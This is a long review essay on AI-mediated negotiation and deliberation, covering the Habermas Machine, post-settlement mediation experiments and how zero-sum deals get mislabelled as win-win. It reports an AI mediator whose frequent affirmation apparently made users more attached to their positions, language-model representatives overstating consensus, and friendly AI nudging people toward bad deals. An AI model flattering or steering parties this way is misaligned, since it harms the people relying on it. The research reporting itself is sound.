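Bergen and Kraus then instructed the dialogue module to affirm less, challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently and test whether the user's hopes were realistic. They also made the critic stricter. In a second study with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 percent, and the critic intervened on 22.2 percent of drafts. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not. It is hard to tell whether the blunter system reduced trust, because there were so few participants and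 no random assignment between the two versions.

Because the system talks to one party at a time, it cannot find a trade that depends on what the others want. Bergen and Kraus plan to run it for every party to a dispute at once and have a human mediator compare the reports. Each party would know that its answers might affect the terms, so it would have a reason to slant them, which the students did not have.

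### Telling a machine

People seem to tell machines some things more readily than they tell other people. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI support for healthier habits, found that participants who kept a diary with the system shared things they would not normally be comfortable telling others, including the death of a relative. They said this was because the system did not seem to judge them. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one.

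Other results are more mixed. Five of the 15 participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them, but some gave shallower answers without a human listener. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), nearly half of the 66 people surveyed after an AI interview said they had felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. But when asked to compare the two, 38 percent leaned toward the human interviewer and 20 percent toward the AI, though the researchers call that question ambiguous. Yang and Nyarko cite one study in which people were more willing to disclose when they believed they were talking to a machine, and another that found no real difference.

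None of the people in these interviews faced an opponent. They might hold back out of embarrassment, which talking to a machine can reduce. A party to a negotiation also holds back because revealing information could cost it money. Someone selling her car may tell a chatbot that she is anxious about her debts but still refuse to tell it the lowest price she would take.

The timing of the question may matter more than who asks it. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer would like best, and that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers. Recommending it before the auction would have led them to undercut one another, but the winner could recommend it afterward and keep the savings. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended it, compared with 94 percent of winners afterward.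 The same reasoning supports post-settlement settlements, in which a mediator looks for improvements only after the parties have a deal.

### Interests that change during the talks

Even an honest answer about preferences can go out of date. Yang and Nyarko describe earlier negotiation software that asked people to score their preferences before bargaining and later used the scores to suggest better packages. Users found some suggestions unattractive because their preferences had since changed. Another system did not let users revise their scores at that stage. A mediator that talks to people in ordinary language has an advantage over a form because it can ask again just before it proposes anything.

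The interview may also change the answers. In Bergen and Kraus's first study, students rated how much each issue mattered on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the AI's frequent affirmation made people more attached to their positions. They did not test this directly, and they do not report these ratings for the less affirming version.

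This makes it harder to judge how well a mediator has learned someone's interests. If a student comes to care more about quiet hours because a chatbot kept calling her wish for them reasonable, a prediction that they matter to her will be accurate partly because the chatbot influenced her. The human mediators also influenced people, who left those conversations caring less about what they had wanted. That may make agreement easier, but whether it is good for the person depends on whether she gave up a whim or something she needed.

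### Disagreeing about whether to search

Chang and colleagues show that parties can disagree about whether to look for a joint gain even when they investigate together and both see everything they find. One example is based on a conflict in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein, in which an oil company wanted to evict farmers from land it planned to use. Eviction gives the company 400 and the farmers nothing. Letting the farmers stay gives the company 500 and the farmers 100 if farming and drilling turn out to be compatible, and gives both nothing if they are not.

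Both sides initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the two activities are compatible. At those odds, letting the farmers stay is worth an average total of 300, compared with 400 from eviction. It is worth more than eviction only if the chance of compatibility is above two-thirds. The more the two sides investigate, the more it costs each of them, but if they discover that the farmers can stay, they have a surplus of 200 to divide.

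How much a party wants to investigate depends on what Chang and colleagues call its negotiation affinity, which is its bargaining power divided by its cost of investigating. Two sides with the same affinity want the same investigation. Otherwise, the side with the higher affinity wants a more thorough one. Suppose the company and the farmers have equal costs, and the farmers have 40 percent of the bargaining power. The farmers can expect 80 of the 200, and some investigations would benefit both sides, though they disagree about how thorough to be. If the farmers have only 20 percent of the power, they can expect 40, and no investigation would benefit them. The company would like to investigate but can't without their cooperation, so it evicts them.

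In the real case, a government official stepped in and discovered that the farmers had already planted their crops and that the company wouldn't need the land until later. Chang and colleagues suggest that he made the two sides' power more equal and made it easier to investigate. An AI mediator could probably do the second more easily than the first.

Lowering the cost of investigation for only one side can hurt the other. When the farmers have 40 percent of the power, they do best if investigating costs the company one and a half times what it costs them. If the company's costs fall much below that, perhaps because only the company has an AI assistant, it will push for a more thorough investigation than the farmers want, and they will have to bear their share of the cost.

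The company could also pay the farmers to take part. When the farmers have 20 percent of the power, this benefits both sides, because without the payments there would be no investigation. When they have 40 percent, the company would do better without the payments and would refuse to allow them.

Another option is to rule out payments, so that each side keeps whatever it gets from the land. The farmers would then gain 100 from a successful search, even if they had only 20 percent of the power. But the company would have to be 80 percent sure, instead of 67 percent, that farming and drilling were compatible before it let the farmers stay, because they could no longer compensate it for the risk. Chang and colleagues find that such a ban can still benefit both sides if their power is unequal enough. If one party is very weak, a mediator might therefore want to get both sides to agree on how to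 divide any gain before asking them to look for one.

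## Proposing trades: experiments with AI mediators in deals and disputes

Parties can settle the division before looking for a gain by negotiating as usual until they have a deal. Howard Raiffa, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed building on such a deal in 1985 and called the method post-settlement settlement. A third party talks to each side in private and proposes a revised deal, which replaces the original only if both accept it. The first deal therefore becomes the baseline, as the $1,500 settlement over the rental deposit would if it were binding. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simpler version in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the agreement.

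### Why people can reveal more after a deal

In Yang and Nyarko's example, the buyer of a web domain hides her deadline while she and the seller negotiate the price. Once they agree on $2,500, he cannot use the deadline against her, because she can refuse any change and keep the deal she has. She can then mention the deadline, and he can admit that he would also like to finish quickly.

One objection is that this is just a second negotiation in which each party has a better fallback. Yang and Nyarko cite research suggesting that better fallbacks may not make people disclose more and may even make them disclose less. They answer that private information is no longer useful as leverage once the price is fixed, so revealing it cannot leave a party worse off.

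That answer is too strong, because the parties still have to divide any new gain. Suppose a transfer this week is worth $400 to the buyer and would cause the seller $100 worth of inconvenience. A mediator who knew both figures and split the gain equally would add $250 to the price, leaving each side $150 better off. If the buyer said the quick transfer was worth only $200 to her, the mediator would add $150, and she would gain $250. She still has a reason to understate how much she values the transfer. But she is now bargaining over a gain of $300 instead of the whole price, and she can do no worse than the deal she already has.

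In tests of earlier software, a sound procedure was not enough to get most pairs to improve an inefficient agreement. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study by Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell, whose program calculated better packages from scores that the parties had entered. Of the 14 pairs that reached this stage with an inefficient agreement, six reopened their deal and three improved it. In a 2016 study by Johannes Gettinger and colleagues, 163 pairs reached an inefficient agreement in a negotiation over bicycle parts. Only 52 of them entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the original 163.

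Among the pairs that reopened their deals, half improved them in the first study and 40 percent in the second, so most of the missed gains were in deals that pairs never tried to improve. Participants in the 1997 study said that going back to the other side revived the uncomfortable part of bargaining. In the 2016 study, only about half of the pairs that entered the post-settlement stage exchanged two or more messages during it. A language model can ask people again what they want, and it can also write the revised deal itself, so that each side only has to accept or reject it.

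### Selling a web domain

Yang and Nyarko tested such a system in January 2026. They recruited 344 US adults online and paired them to play the buyer and seller of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each person read private instructions for their role, chatted by text and could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms.

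Pairs in the control group kept their original deal. After each pair in the treatment group reached a deal, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, interviewed each side separately for three minutes. The model had the agreement and a transcript of the negotiation but not the participants' private instructions, though participants could paste in parts of them. It then used both interviews to write a revised agreement, which each person separately accepted or rejected.

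Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, one side accepted it in nine, and neither did in one. People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.38 to 1.11). They also rated the agreement 0.71 points higher for fairness and their satisfaction with the process 0.64 points higher. They did not find the agreement significantly clearer.

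The revisions left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two, but they added other terms. Seventy proposals specified when the sale would close or how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered how the seller would transfer the domain and who would pay the fees. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had anything in the space for such terms, and those entries mostly restated the price or who would own the domain.

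Participants showed no sign of holding back easy concessions in the first stage to trade them in the second. The treatment group knew that an AI would look for improvements, yet 16 percent of its original agreements included a term besides the price, compared with 10 percent in the control group.

### Did both sides gain?

Yang and Nyarko conclude from the acceptance rate that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. The inference is reasonable because anyone who expected to lose could refuse, and 11 of the 150 individual decisions were refusals. But it assumes that participants weighed the new terms carefully and that the terms mattered to them.

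Both assumptions are open to doubt. The researchers told the treatment group that the AI would try to find "win-win improvements". They also told everyone that they could earn up to $3 extra depending on how good their final agreement was, including its non-price terms, and that they were not competing with their partner for this bonus. A participant could reasonably have thought that a longer contract would earn more. And because nobody had to transfer a domain or wait for a payment, participants lost nothing by agreeing to a deadline.

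The researchers did not assign points to the possible terms, so they could not check whether each person's payoff had risen. In the iron, coal and sulfur task, anyone can calculate that trading iron for coal gives each side $600 more, whereas a promise to complete the sale within a week had no assigned value here. Some of the added terms could have just moved money from one person to the other. If the original deal did not mention a $50 transfer fee and the revision made the buyer pay it, a buyer who had expected to split the fee would lose $25, although the price had not changed.

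The higher satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because the control group had no comparable conversation after the negotiation. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that people may have been responding to the attention, to what they thought the researchers wanted, or to the offer of a "win-win". The model also seems to have raised some ideas people did not want. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a position on it clearly wanted it. The model had instructions to suggest possible terms after asking about the person's background, so it may well have been the one to bring up recognition or promotion.

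I would guess that many of the revisions were small improvements, since buyers and sellers usually both benefit from knowing when a sale will close. <br>

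## Drafting statements that a divided group can endorse

Unlike the buyer and seller of a web domain, people arguing about immigration or the voting age have no short list of terms to settle, so an AI mediator usually tries to write a statement that as many of them as possible will endorse. Endorsing a statement does not commit anyone to paying for anything, so agreement is easier to reach than in a negotiation, but it is also harder to tell what people have agreed to.

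### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

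1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several statements.
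5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member criticizes the winner in private. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, the method compares the strength of the victories. Nearly identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all 16 statements.

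In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version that combined predicted scores instead of rankings. It could pick the draft with the highest average score, or the draft with the highest score from its least satisfied member. Both rules assume that the strength of different people's feelings can be compared. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable and warn that relying on it may reward people who exaggerate.

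The earlier study involved 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, divided into 746 groups. Participants preferred the system's statements more than 70 percent of the time over those of a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65 percent of the time over the best opinions that people had written. The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests that the statements were not just generalities that anyone would accept.

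A draft can leave out a change that members of the group want. In one example from the study, about whether to lower speed limits, the system's draft kept several of the reasons given by two of the three participants but left out the reductions they wanted. The first participant wanted some limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced, the second wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The draft called the current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

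### What the experiments found

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

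The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's speed is a more certain advantage, because it wrote a statement in seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

A separate group of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. The researchers also write in their summary that these judges rated the machine's statements higher for fairness, but the detailed results are less favorable. The judges thought the human statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

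Criticism from the members improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. People might like a text better simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. Participants ranked that version's statements higher.

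Members' positions also moved closer together. The researchers asked everyone for their position before and after the session, and subtracted the percentage in the minority from the percentage in the majority. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person switching to the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

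Reading the other members' opinions without a mediator had no such effect in a comparison group of 372 people. Human mediators may also produce the effect, since the researchers found similar movement when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Tessler and colleagues measured how the statements treated minority opinions by converting each text into a list of numbers and locating it on a line between a plain yes and a plain no. The minority averaged 29 percent of the members, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the statements were criticized and revised, the weight rose to 0.36. The statements moved toward the minority even though the members moved on average toward the majority. This measure captures only how far a text leans to one side, so a statement halfway between raising taxes and leaving them alone could still ignore the minority's reasons.

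Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a final test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The group met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include.

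Agreement within the groups rose again, and on five questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence for a shift was weaker on the other three questions, which concerned national pride, the minimum wage and carbon emissions. Opinion on Brexit did not change. People who agree that the minimum wage should rise may still disagree about whether to raise it by 10 pence or £5.

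### Looking for statements that cross camps

Bridging systems look for statements that people support even though they disagree about most other things. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain how two of these systems work in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. One is Polis, which Taiwan used to consult the public about regulating Uber. People submit short comments and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies comments likely to win approval in every group.

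Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, asks users to rate whether a note on a post is helpful. It explains the ratings with a formula:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The last term accounts for raters supporting a note because they share its viewpoint. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings and selects notes with a high helpfulness score.

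Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, so its approval is 80 percent. The second note has 70 percent approval on each side. If the two sides' viewpoints are −1 and 1, and the first two terms are zero, the first note's helpfulness is 0.5 and the second's is 0.7. The second note therefore ranks higher, although fewer people find it helpful.

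A statement can have support across a divided group without having majority support on any side. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30 and 35 percent approve of another. A bridging rule that ranks statements by approval in the less enthusiastic party will prefer the second, even though about two-thirds of each party does not approve of it. Revel and Pénigaud also report a concern that the Community Notes method may sort raters into opposing camps even when the ratings contain no such division.

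Bridging systems help find compatible issues, but if two camps want opposite things, statements about that conflict will score low and may go unseen. Polis reduces this risk by also showing which comments divide the groups.

### Choosing a set of statements

A third approach is to write several statements, since one may not be enough. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a system that does this, with each statement representing an equal share of the population. For 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

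The system writes one statement at a time. It scores each candidate by how much the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters would like it, and looks for the text with the highest score. It then assigns those 20 people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining 80.

Fish and colleagues proved that if at least 20 people would all rate some statement 8 out of 10 or higher, this method gives at least one of them a statement that he or she rates 8 or higher. The same holds for any other rating, and for any statement that someone could write, not just those the system considered.

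This guarantee is fairly weak for individuals. It could leave 19 of those 20 people with statements they dislike, and it offers nothing to a group of 15 with an unusual view. It also assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A 2025 sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, proves a looser guarantee for models that make limited errors.

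In a trial, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and condensed their answers into five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The five statements could represent people who disagree about abortion, but a legislature would still have to choose one law.

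The three approaches can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a town has $1 million to divide between its library and its swimming pool. Sixty residents want most of it to go to the library, and 40 want most of it to go to the pool. They rate three statements out of 10:

| Statement | 60 library supporters | 40 pool supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend most of the money on the library | 10 | 0 | 6 |
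| Spend most of the money on the pool | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Spend the money fairly on the services residents value | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A bridging rule would choose the fairness statement, as would either score-based rule that Bakker and colleagues used. The Schulze method would choose the library statement, because it beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. Fish and colleagues' method would produce three statements for the library and two for the pool.

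The Habermas Machine's voting rule protects a minority only if the model drafts a compromise that enough members of the majority prefer to their own position. The experiments suggest that this often happened, but it may be less likely when the majority expects to gain by refusing to compromise.

### Agreeing on words and agreeing on a budget

Suppose the town adopts the statement about fairness, and 96 of the 100 residents sign it, while the other four complain that it is empty. The council still has to divide the $1 million, and the budget is as much a distributive issue as it was before. Every $100,000 the council moves from the library to the pool pleases 40 residents and disappoints 60. If residents care only about how much their preferred service receives, no division is better for both groups than another.

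The statement might still be of some use. If the mayor had wanted to spend the money on a new car, 96 signatures would make that harder to defend. An AI mediator could also write a more informative statement, for example that residents want to fund both services but disagree about how much each should get. It might inspire fewer people, but the council would know what it still had to decide.

Endorsing a text for different reasons is less of a problem when the text specifies what will happen. Suppose shopkeepers want a street closed to cars on Saturdays to attract more customers, and parents want it closed to make their children safer. The council can close the street without resolving that difference. The shopkeepers may change their minds if sales fall, but everyone knew what they were supporting. In the budget example, however, library supporters and pool supporters can sign the same sentence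 while expecting opposite decisions.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to detect this. They ask people whether a text would permit each of a set of specific actions, and score their disagreement:

**disagreement = 4 × share who answer yes × share who answer no**

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if they are evenly divided. They then average it over all the actions. (The full version also allows for people who can't decide.)

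Suppose an AI mediator asks the residents whether their statement permits giving $700,000 to the library and $300,000 to the pool. If the 60 library supporters answer yes and the 40 pool supporters answer no, the score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. If the statement instead said that each service should get $500,000, everyone would answer no and the score would be 0. A mediator could run this check before announcing that a group has agreed.

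Vague statements may win broader support, so *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a vague statement. Fish and colleagues likewise asked for statements that express a person's whole view, because they expected statements about separate aspects of it to be vague and inoffensive.

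Dong and colleagues also expected more ambiguous statements to attract broader support, but did not find this when they applied their measure to two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is evidence against dismissing every popular statement as vague. However, the researchers used language models to imitate the people judging the texts, and had checked this method against real people's answers in only one policy area.

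The result may also not hold for a system that drafts 16 statements and keeps the one it predicts people will like best, because such a system searches for popular wording much harder than someone posting a comment does. Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in groups of five, but in their 2026 paper they warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements".

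### Whether the agreement lasts

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions immediately before and after each session, so the changes they found may have faded within a week. Revel and Pénigaud cite research by James Fishkin and colleagues, who found that a weekend of deliberation could still influence how people wanted to vote a year later. But those participants received balanced information and spoke to each other, whereas users of the Habermas Machine did neither.

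Better conversations do not necessarily bring people's positions closer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed.

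A more recent experiment, Revel's *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), also measured the quality of the discussion rather than the decision. It studied 1,173 people in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. Their groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those of groups that did no such preparation, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members reflected alone. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. This supports using AI before a discussion, but it does not replicate the Habermas Machine, which replaces the discussion.

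There is some evidence that unclear wording causes trouble later. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Hall and Paschal of prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen and sometimes disagree about whether it did. A language model scored the contracts for clarity. Given one contract that was later disputed and one that was not, the scores would identify the disputed one about three times in four. Dong and colleagues also mention Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, in which it was unclear what a "yes" vote would have authorized. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear enough.

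Deliberation can help settle a zero-sum choice if people discuss the rule for making it. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, and a hospital could not have chosen between patients using only a statement that the system should be fair. Many rounds of public consultation led to a formula that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years, which is one reason the researchers hope AI can speed up such work.

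### Critics and the developers' replies

Revel and Pénigaud object to treating a machine's summary as the will of the people. They argue that no such will exists independently of the method used to measure it, so a summary can suggest a direction but should never bind anyone. They also note that Habermas thought people change their minds by giving each other reasons, and that adding up written statements cannot replace this. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

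Tessler and colleagues, who developed the system, accept much of this criticism. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, and as preparation for a vote or a negotiation. They acknowledge that private written exchanges may do little to build trust or empathy, but say that people face less social pressure and can be more candid. These replies are reasonable for an advisory system, but in making them the developers also concede that a group can endorse a statement without having made a decision.

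Another objection is that the system should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should do so. The developers answer that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a continuing disagreement. That is possible, but in the experiments they asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, and they trained the reward model to predict how participants ranked statements. A system trained to predict whether people think a statement accurately describes their disagreement might choose different statements.

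The same paper summarizes the criticism in Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. In the library and pool example, the choice of voting rule determines which statement wins. The developers reply that the rule is at least visible and others can replace it. The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in the example, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement between their score-based rules, perhaps because the drafts were too similar.

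Revel and Pénigaud also worry that people cannot check how a language model has used their opinions, whereas anyone can understand a vote count. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing each person how the system expects them to rank the drafts and letting them correct it. This would help with honest errors, but it would also make it easier for people to influence the result by misreporting what they want, a risk the developers acknowledge. Since criticism shifted the statements toward the minority, a member might learn to exaggerate their objections.

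The method is also unproven for large groups. Revel and Pénigaud say it would require training a separate reward model for every participant, but the published system uses a single model that reads each person's opinion. A more serious limitation is that the experiments involved groups of about five. The developers propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. If a fifth of the residents held an unpopular view, each table would have two of them on average. If the first round dropped their view, the later rounds could not recover it.

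### Public use since 2025

In July 2025, Washington, D.C. used a deliberation platform from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab at a public session on how the city's government should use AI. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, city officials' main conclusion was that residents want AI to make it easier to deal with the government. This could help the city set priorities, but it doesn't settle which services should get the technology first or what the city should spend less on to pay for it.

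In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still listed basic unanswered questions about real use, including whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome had political consequences. In the experiments, members had little to lose by endorsing a statement. The residents in the budget example would have reason to reject wording that the other side could later use to claim the money.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and responding to a long discussion takes more time than most people have. But such representatives may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language models to recreate 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each model one person's initial answer. In two follow-up analyses meant to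 make the comparison fairer, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The simulated groups' consensus was also a poor guide to whether they had found the right answer. A logic puzzle differs from a political dispute, but a city that let AI representatives settle its budget could end up with an agreement that its residents would not have reached themselves.

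## How a zero-sum dispute gets labelled mutually beneficial

A mediator that is too quick to see agreement in a dispute over money can cost one party a lot, whereas little is lost if AI representatives agree too easily about a logic puzzle. A false win-win is an outcome presented as benefiting every party when at least one is worse off than the relevant baseline. Several ordinary mistakes can produce one without anyone lying, and most of them are hard to spot in the signed agreement.

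### Trades that do not exist

The two nurses both value having Christmas off at 60 points and New Year's Day off at 40. A mediator interviews them separately. One talks for ten minutes about her family's Christmas dinner, while the other is shy and says either day would be nice. The mediator concludes that their priorities differ, gives Christmas to the first and New Year's Day to the second, and tells them each is getting the day she cares about more. The second nurse gets 40 points, but a coin toss for Christmas would have given her 50 on average.

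Any mediator that estimates priorities will sometimes find a difference where there is none. In the roommate study by Bergen and Kraus, the typical error in judging what a student wanted was 0.61 for the AI and 0.95 for the human mediators. Suppose a mediator rates how much each party cares about each issue on a five-point scale, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.61. To find a trade between two issues, it combines four of these ratings, so its typical error grows to about 1.2 points. If the parties had identical priorities, it would still find a gap of a point or more about 40 percent of the time. With errors of 0.95, it would find one about 60 percent of the time. More issues make the problem worse, because the mediator will probably propose the trade with the largest apparent gap, and large gaps are more likely to contain large errors.

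Asking people to score their priorities only partly helps. Hale and Gratch had participants score their priorities before and after the jersey dispute. The average rank correlation between the two lists was 0.58, so many people had reordered their priorities. Some had probably changed their minds for good reasons, but a trade that suited the first list might not suit the second.

A proposal can also look like a trade without producing a gain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied language models that bargained over several issues at once. When the models had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on what each side valued. These models were negotiating, not mediating,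 but a party who reads "you give this and get that" still can't tell from the wording whether the swap is worth making.

### Comparing a deal with the wrong alternative

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) analyzes a negotiation game for language models that has 720 possible deals. If the parties choose an unacceptable deal, they all get their fallbacks, so every acceptable deal is better than an unacceptable one. A mediator could therefore accurately tell the parties that they can all gain by agreeing. But nearly all the acceptable deals lie on the Pareto frontier, so choosing a different one to improve one party's score almost always lowers another's. Without the rule about fallbacks, 705 of the 720 deals would be on the frontier.

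As with the price of the car, a mediator that keeps pointing out that a deal is better for everyone than no deal is then correct, but it doesn't address the disagreement over how to divide the gain.

A mediator can also misjudge a party's fallback. The tenant who was suing for her $3,000 deposit had an 80 percent chance of winning, which made going to court worth $900 to her after costs. If a mediator persuades her that her chance is only 60 percent, she will expect to net $300, and a $600 settlement will look like a gain of $300 when it is really a loss of $300. Mediators normally test whether people's hopes are realistic, but one that is too pessimistic about everyone's alternatives will make almost any settlement look good for both sides.

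### Small gains around a large loss

The tenant's settlement was $1,500, and even with a letter of reference added, it left her $700 short of her expected award. A mediator could correctly call the letter a joint gain, but calling the whole settlement mutually beneficial would hide the shortfall.

If the mediator adds several terms like this, most of the agreement will describe things both sides want, and only one line may give the amount of money. Someone who counted terms would conclude that the parties had cooperated on nearly everything.

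Post-settlement mediation is especially prone to this mislabelling. Yang and Nyarko's system nearly always left the price alone. This is a sensible way to avoid making anyone worse off than under the existing deal, but it also preserves whatever advantage one side had when the parties agreed on the price.

### People who sign deals they should refuse

A mediator might reply that nobody had to accept. But experiments have shown that people sometimes accept deals that are worse than their fallbacks.

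In *The agreement bias in negotiation*, Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010) reported two experiments in which there was no zone of possible agreement. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, the 2014 version of the study, describes the task as a real-estate deal in which the parties' best option was to walk away. People negotiating alone were significantly less likely to walk away than teams of two or three, and even one teammate made a difference.

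The second experiment supported two explanations. The side that had to process more information benefited more from a teammate, which suggests that lone negotiators had trouble judging whether the parties' interests overlapped. Lone negotiators also came across as more agreeable, and agreeable behavior was associated with a higher chance of agreement, which suggests that some of them were worried about being liked. An AI mediator could help negotiators judge the overlap by checking the figures, but it might worsen the worry about being liked if people felt rude turning down its proposal.

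The word "agreement" can lead people to choose a worse option. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel and colleagues asked participants to choose between two options. Calling the worse option "Agreement" instead of "Option A" made participants significantly more likely to choose it, and calling the better one "Impasse" instead of "Option B" made them more likely to avoid it. When people negotiated in person, many of them took a deal that was worse than their best alternative. The label "win-win" could plausibly have a similar effect, although the researchers did not test it.

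Acceptance also depends on who proposes the terms and how they behave. Yang and Nyarko cite research showing that people judge terms more favorably when a neutral third party proposes them than when the other side does. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, review an experiment in which 67 percent of pairs reached a deal when the buyer was told to copy the seller's body language, compared with 12.5 percent when the buyer was not. Some of the extra deals may have been good ones, but Schweinsberg and colleagues also cite evidence that rapport can lead negotiators to agree to something against their own interests. AI mediators may have the same effect because they are good at sounding friendly.

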